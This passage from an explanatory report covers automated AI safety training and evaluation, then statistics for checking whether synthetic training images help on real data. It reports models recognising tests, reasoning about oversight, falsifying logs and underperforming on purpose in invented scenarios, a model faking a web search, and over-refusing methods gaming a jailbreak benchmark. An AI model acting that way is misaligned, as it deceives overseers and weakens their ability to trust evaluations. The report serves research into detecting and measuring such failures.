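A method's result on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. For example, raising a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The method's overall result was the geometric mean of these fractions, which drops to zero if even one benchmark score fails to improve.

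Chen and colleagues then ran three more checks. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. They also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. Finally, they used Petri, an auditing program in which one language model invents conversations to provoke a failure and then judges the responses. The trained models did better in these audits for almost every failure.

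These are good results, but the unseen benchmarks varied in how independent they were. The hallucination benchmark was a different dataset, while the power-seeking benchmark consisted of other games from a collection the agents had already been optimising for. The Petri audits were more independent, though one Claude model both invented the scenarios and judged the answers.

In a separate experiment, agents that worked on a single benchmark made gains that generally did not carry over to others. One team had only one prompt-injection benchmark to work on, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also improved their scores on it, but their average change on other benchmarks was close to zero.

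On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that Chen and colleagues disqualified because the model refused too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. Choosing a method by this benchmark alone would have favoured a less useful model.

Even with several benchmarks, the method that scored highest was not always the best. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by benchmark score and audited four of them with Petri on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

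| Rank by benchmark score | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking had almost all the benefit of those at the top, so benchmark scores helped separate bad methods from decent ones but hardly distinguished decent ones from the best. Four methods per failure are too few to tell whether the benefit levels off.

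For all ten failures, the chosen methods also lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. They still passed the study's check on general ability, because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and human researchers closed 20%. The humans had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' result was the best of many attempts, so the comparison is weak evidence about who is better at research.

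Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. But here Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test score is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Safety training on invented scenarios could encourage this pattern, because a model can satisfy the training by learning to behave well either in general or only in scenarios that look invented.

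Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model commented on being tested. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two released models trained on dilemmas resembling Anthropic's tests. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that such training was a likely cause of the comments.

Safety training on invented scenarios can't be the only reason a model mentions being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports how OpenAI's o3 model changed as it trained to become more capable, before any safety training. On invented safety tests, the share of responses in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model had not trained on tests of that kind.

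OpenAI also measured metagaming, a broader category that includes any reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored. The table compares o3 late in its capability training with the released model, which had also received safety training.

| Invented test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
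| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The model appeared to do very well on the log test, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether it learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. On the other test, both rates rose, so metagaming doesn't always go with good behaviour.

Invented tests are also easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether each transcript came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. They also measured how often the model that produced the transcripts had reasoned about oversight.

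| Source of the transcripts | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Tests built from real conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. A model that can spot a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. But the last column shows that the model often reasoned about oversight without being asked, and hardly ever did so in ordinary use.

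### Tests built from real usage

The tests in the second row come from deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user. An unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release, and the researchers can later compare this forecast with the actual rate.

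Across three releases, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The method correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half between releases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got 7 right.

For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It also underestimated how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator but act as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

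Agentic tasks are harder to replay because a tool's response depends on files and services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in replays of internal coding sessions at OpenAI. At first, when another model was asked to pick the real session, it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model could use the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses. The real and imitated sessions had similar rates of misbehaviour.

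Outside researchers don't have access to such records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The paper's forecasts for recent models were within a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agentic work as for the others. Old chat conversations evidently have the same gap in covering agentic work as chat-based safety training.

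Sheahan and Carroll also found some support for testing models on invented scenarios. They ranked 11 models from several companies by how often each misbehaved on WildChat, and the ranking almost perfectly matched one based on Petri's invented scenarios (rank correlation 0.973). They caution that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as hallucination, rather than the serious failures Petri was designed to find.

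Real usage is least helpful for rare, serious failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but they still recommend other tests for the rarest dangers.

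## How can one tell, in a given case, whether the gap was filled?

A developer who has too few real foggy images for training usually has too few for testing too. Kulynych and colleagues illustrate this problem with a hospital that adds synthetic patients to its training records. Tests on the hospital's own patients show an improvement. But at another hospital with different patients, the improvement could vanish or turn into a loss, and the developers have no data they could use to detect this.

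A few hundred real cases may still be enough for a test, but they are easy to waste, so the order of the steps matters.

### Setting real cases aside

The developer should set the test cases aside before building the generator. As *Physical AI* (2026) points out, recordings used to fit a simulator can't show that the fit is accurate, and trials used to select a robot policy can't certify it. A developer with 600 real foggy images might use 100 to adjust the generator, 100 to choose among models and 400 for a final test. If they change the generator after seeing the final scores, those 400 images have become tuning data.

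The developer should split the images into training and test sets by place, person, sensor or source, depending on what will be new to the model in use. A random split isn't enough, because a car that films one foggy street for a minute records hundreds of nearly identical frames, and some of them would end up in both sets. A detector that will always run on the same ten cameras needs test images from new days, and a skin-cancer classifier meant for other hospitals needs them from a hospital that supplied none of the training images.

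The test cases should also resemble the condition as it occurs where the model will be used. If photographers stay home in the densest fog, for example, a test made from their pictures will be too easy.

### Four models to compare

A single score on the real test says little about the synthetic data. The developer needs other models to compare it with, as in this invented example:

| Addition to the training set | Accuracy on real fog |
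|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| 1,000 altered copies of existing images | 56% |
| 1,000 synthetic fog images | 62% |
| 1,000 real fog images | 75% |

The model trained with synthetic fog scores 12 points higher than the model with nothing added, but ordinary augmentation gives 6 of those points, probably because the model sees more images and trains for longer. A developer who hadn't trained the model with ordinary augmentation would credit all 12 points to the synthetic images. The model with extra real fog shows how much improvement was possible. Real fog images may be too scarce for a full set of 1,000, but even 100 are informative. If those 100 help as much as 1,000 synthetic ones, the developer may prefer to take more photographs.

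All the models should get the same number of training steps and the same effort in choosing settings, because differences in either could affect the results. In *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026), models learned to locate people's joints from 1,589 real images, with or without synthetic ones. The models with synthetic images did better on the same 280 real test images, but the paper does not attribute the improvement to the synthetic data, because those models also had larger training sets and a different number of training steps.

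Ordinary augmentation can be a strong control. In the weld experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 500 real images per class with ordinary augmentation gave higher recall (80.5%) than 2,000 real images without it (77.5%). Van Etten's extra crops of real aircraft were a similarly strong control.

Another useful control, if the generator allows it, is to train on synthetic images without the target condition. If synthetic street scenes without fog improve the score on real fog as much as foggy ones do, the benefit didn't come from covering fog.

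In *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*, Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan (2026) report a promising result without such controls. To detect workers' hands near a saw, including hands in gloves, they used an image editor to add accessories to the hands in 6,507 training photographs. They trained a detector first on the original and edited photographs together, then on the originals alone. On 1,000 real photographs of gloved hands, its mAP was 0.921, compared with 0.740 for a detector trained only on the originals.

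The test was real, but the training schedule allowed the augmented detector about six times as many steps as the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained each version three times, and the results varied so much by chance that the 95% interval for the average gain runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 43. A stricter version of mAP, which requires tighter boxes around the hands, rose by only about a point. The edited photographs may well have helped, but a matched control and more training runs would make that much clearer.

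### Tests across generators

While real cases are scarce, a developer can learn something by training with one generator and testing with another. Suppose one program computes fog from optics and an image model paints it (the numbers are again invented):

| Synthetic fog in training | Tested on computed fog | Tested on painted fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 54% |
| Computed | 92% | 58% |
| Painted | 61% | 90% |

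Training on computed fog improves the classifier's score by 37 points on computed fog but only 4 on painted fog. Most of what it learned is evidently specific to the generator.

Classifiers can easily learn the artifacts that a generator leaves in its images. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) describes classifiers that were each trained to tell real images from one generator's fakes. They caught far more fakes from that generator than from others, where their recall was often close to zero. Each classifier had learned its own generator's artifacts and treated everything else as real.

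When a second generator is used to check the first, the two should work in different ways. In *Generalized Synthetic Image Detection with Enhanced RGB-Noise Representation Learning* (2026), a fake-image detector trained on images from one generative adversarial network (GAN) was almost perfect on images from other GANs, but its area under the ROC curve fell to 0.87 on images from DALL-E 2, a diffusion model. GANs apparently leave similar traces, so a second GAN would have been a poor check on the first.

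Passing a cross-generator test is still weaker evidence than passing a test on real data. Both fog generators might leave the streets as busy as in clear weather, and then neither test would expose the mistake. *Synthetic Dataset Evaluation Based on Generalized Cross Validation* (2025) strengthens the comparison by training and testing models across the synthetic dataset and several related real datasets that share some of its labels.

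### Rehearsing on a withheld condition

If there are no real cases, as with Waymo's flooded cul-de-sac, the developer can first try the method on a condition that has plenty of real data. For example, they could remove every rainy scene from the training set, generate synthetic rain with the method they plan to use for floods, and test on the real rainy scenes they removed. Those scenes must also stay out of the data used to fit the generator and choose settings.

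Because real rain is available, the developer can also train a model on it and calculate how much of the gap the synthetic rain filled:

share filled = (R_synthetic − R_control) / (R_real − R_control)

Here each R is a score on real rain, and the control uses ordinary augmentation. If the scores are 60% for the control, 68% with synthetic rain and 80% with real rain, synthetic rain filled 40% of the gap. Repeating the test with snow, night and low sun would show how much the result depends on the condition. A method that fills 35% to 45% of every gap is a safer choice for floods than one that fills 80% of one gap and makes another worse.

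A rehearsal with rain can't show that floods will behave the same way, and its result will probably be too optimistic. The web images used to pretrain an image model include many more rainy streets than flooded ones. The driving model may also have been pretrained on rainy scenes, so removing them from the final training set may not make rain new to it. And engineers who know how rain appears in lidar data can correct a generator's mistakes, but they may have nothing to compare its flooded streets with.

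A failed rehearsal is therefore more informative than a successful one. If the method can't fill the gap for rain with all these advantages, the developer has little reason to trust it for floods. The developer can make the rehearsal more realistic by withholding a condition that is also rare on the web.

### Losses outside the target condition

Training on synthetic fog can also make a model less accurate in clear air. Suppose fog makes up 2% of a car's driving, and accuracy rises by 20 points in fog but falls by half a point in clear air. The gain adds 0.4 points to overall accuracy and the loss subtracts 0.49, so the model makes slightly more errors. It could still be better if errors in fog are more dangerous, but the developer needs to measure accuracy in both conditions to decide.

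Detecting a small loss requires a large test set. If the old and new models disagree on 2% of clear-air images, reliably detecting a fall of half a point takes about 6,300 of those images. This is usually feasible because developers have plenty of clear-air images. The developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable and check that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. A statistically nonsignificant loss is not enough, because the test may have been too small to detect a real one.

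The outcome can depend heavily on how the developer uses the synthetic data. In the glove experiment, the detector trained on both original and edited photographs also scored 8.7 points higher on the ordinary test. A detector trained only on edited photographs scored 15.2 points lower than one trained on the originals.

### How many real cases are enough?

Suppose the control is right on 60% of real fog images, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 70%. They accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the rise if it exists. On a normal curve, these choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, which add up to 2.80. The number of cases needed is

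n = 2.80² σ² / δ²

where δ is the improvement and σ² is the variance of the difference between the models on one case. If each model has its own test set, σ² is the sum of the two models' variances:

n = 7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

That is 353 cases per model, or about 700 in total. Detecting a rise of only 5 points, to 65%, would take almost 1,470 cases per model.

Testing both models on the same cases is much cheaper. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, cases that both models get right or both get wrong carry no information about which is better. If the new model fixes a share b of the cases and breaks a share c, then δ = b − c and

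σ² = b + c − (b − c)²

The table applies this to a rise from 60% to 70%.

| Cases the new model fixes | Cases it breaks | Shared test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 18% | 353 |
| 17% | 7% | 181 |
| 11% | 1% | 86 |

The top row applies if the two models' errors are unrelated. In practice, models tend to fail on the same cases. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that, across 40 comparisons between language models, testing both models on the same questions reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

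Many real tests of rare conditions have only 20 or 50 cases. The table shows 95% Wilson intervals for a single model's true accuracy.

| Real test cases | If the model scores 60% | If the model scores 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% to 78% | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 46% to 72% | 56% to 81% |
| 200 | 53% to 67% | 63% to 76% |
| 350 | 55% to 65% | 65% to 75% |

If each model is tested on its own set of 50 cases, a true rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% would reach statistical significance only about one time in five. With 20 cases each, it would do so about one time in ten, and the better model would score no higher than the other roughly three times in ten. A small test can still detect a large gain. For example, if the new model gets right 24% of cases that the old one got wrong, and gets wrong 4% that the old one got right, accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and testing both models on the same 47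 or so cases is enough to detect the difference.

Wilson's method matters for tests this small because the usual formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, makes the intervals too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed this in simulations with 100 cases, where the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For a model that gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, while Wilson's interval runs from 84% to 100%.

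These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but 350 images from seven foggy mornings are not. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that a claim about how well a robot hand handles new objects depends on how many objects the test contains. Repeated trials with the same few objects don't make up for testing too few.

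When more real cases can't be collected, a simulator can sometimes narrow the interval through the correction method that Badithela and colleagues used, provided that simulated and real outcomes match in most cases.

### Realism and feature distance

Checking whether the synthetic images look right cannot replace a test on real data. People judge a picture as a whole, while a model may depend on a detail they overlook, such as the engines that Stable Diffusion got wrong on its Airbuses. Automatic similarity measures have the same weakness. Bhardwaj and colleagues' edited photographs were almost identical to the originals on whole-image measures, largely because the editor left the background alone. Yet the detector trained on the originals scored 47 points lower on the edited test photographs than on the unedited ones. On real gloves it scored only 13 points lower, so the edited photographs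 greatly exaggerated the problem.

Feature distance is a more sophisticated measure. A pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers, its features, and a formula compares the real and synthetic lists. The simplest version averages each set's features and measures the distance between the averages. Zhang and colleagues used a more sensitive version and found that generators with smaller distances generally produced more useful training data, so feature distance can help a developer decide which generator to try first. But Zhang and colleagues caution that closeness in these features isn't the same as closeness in what matters for the task.

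The measure fails in some easily constructed cases. The formula compares only images, so wrong labels don't affect it. Exact copies of the real images would have a distance of zero but add nothing new. A developer with no real fog images can measure the distance only to clear-weather images, which favours synthetic fog so thin that it hardly covers the gap.

### Reading the results

In the table below, "up" means the model scored higher than the one with nothing added, by more than chance would explain. The control is the model with ordinary augmentation, and comparisons with it use the real test.

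| Synthetic test | Real test | Against the control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Better | The synthetic data filled at least part of the gap. |
| Up | Not up | No better | The gap is hidden, if the real test could have detected a useful gain. Otherwise the question is open. |
| Not up | Up | Better | The synthetic data filled at least part of the gap, and the synthetic test missed it. |
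| Up or not up | Up | No better | The model improved, but more images or longer training can explain it. |

A higher score on the synthetic test alone does show that the model can learn from the data. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) uses such a test only as a check of this kind before the real evaluation, and states that it is "not a transfer result".

The score can rise on the real test alone when the synthetic cases are so easy that the model already gets nearly all of them right. The developer should still repeat the training a few times to rule out luck.

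If the synthetic data does no better than the control, it may still contain useful information, but the developer could have got the same improvement from rotated and recoloured photographs with almost no effort.

The hardest result to interpret is a score on real data that barely changes. The invented fog classifier from the beginning gained 37 points on synthetic fog and 2 points on 200 real images. Suppose it corrected 16 errors on the real images and made 12 new ones. The 95% interval for its real gain then runs from about −3 to +7 points. This interval excludes any gain close to 37 points, so most of the synthetic gain did not carry over to real images. A real gain of 5 points remains possible, but reliably detecting it would take about 430 real images.
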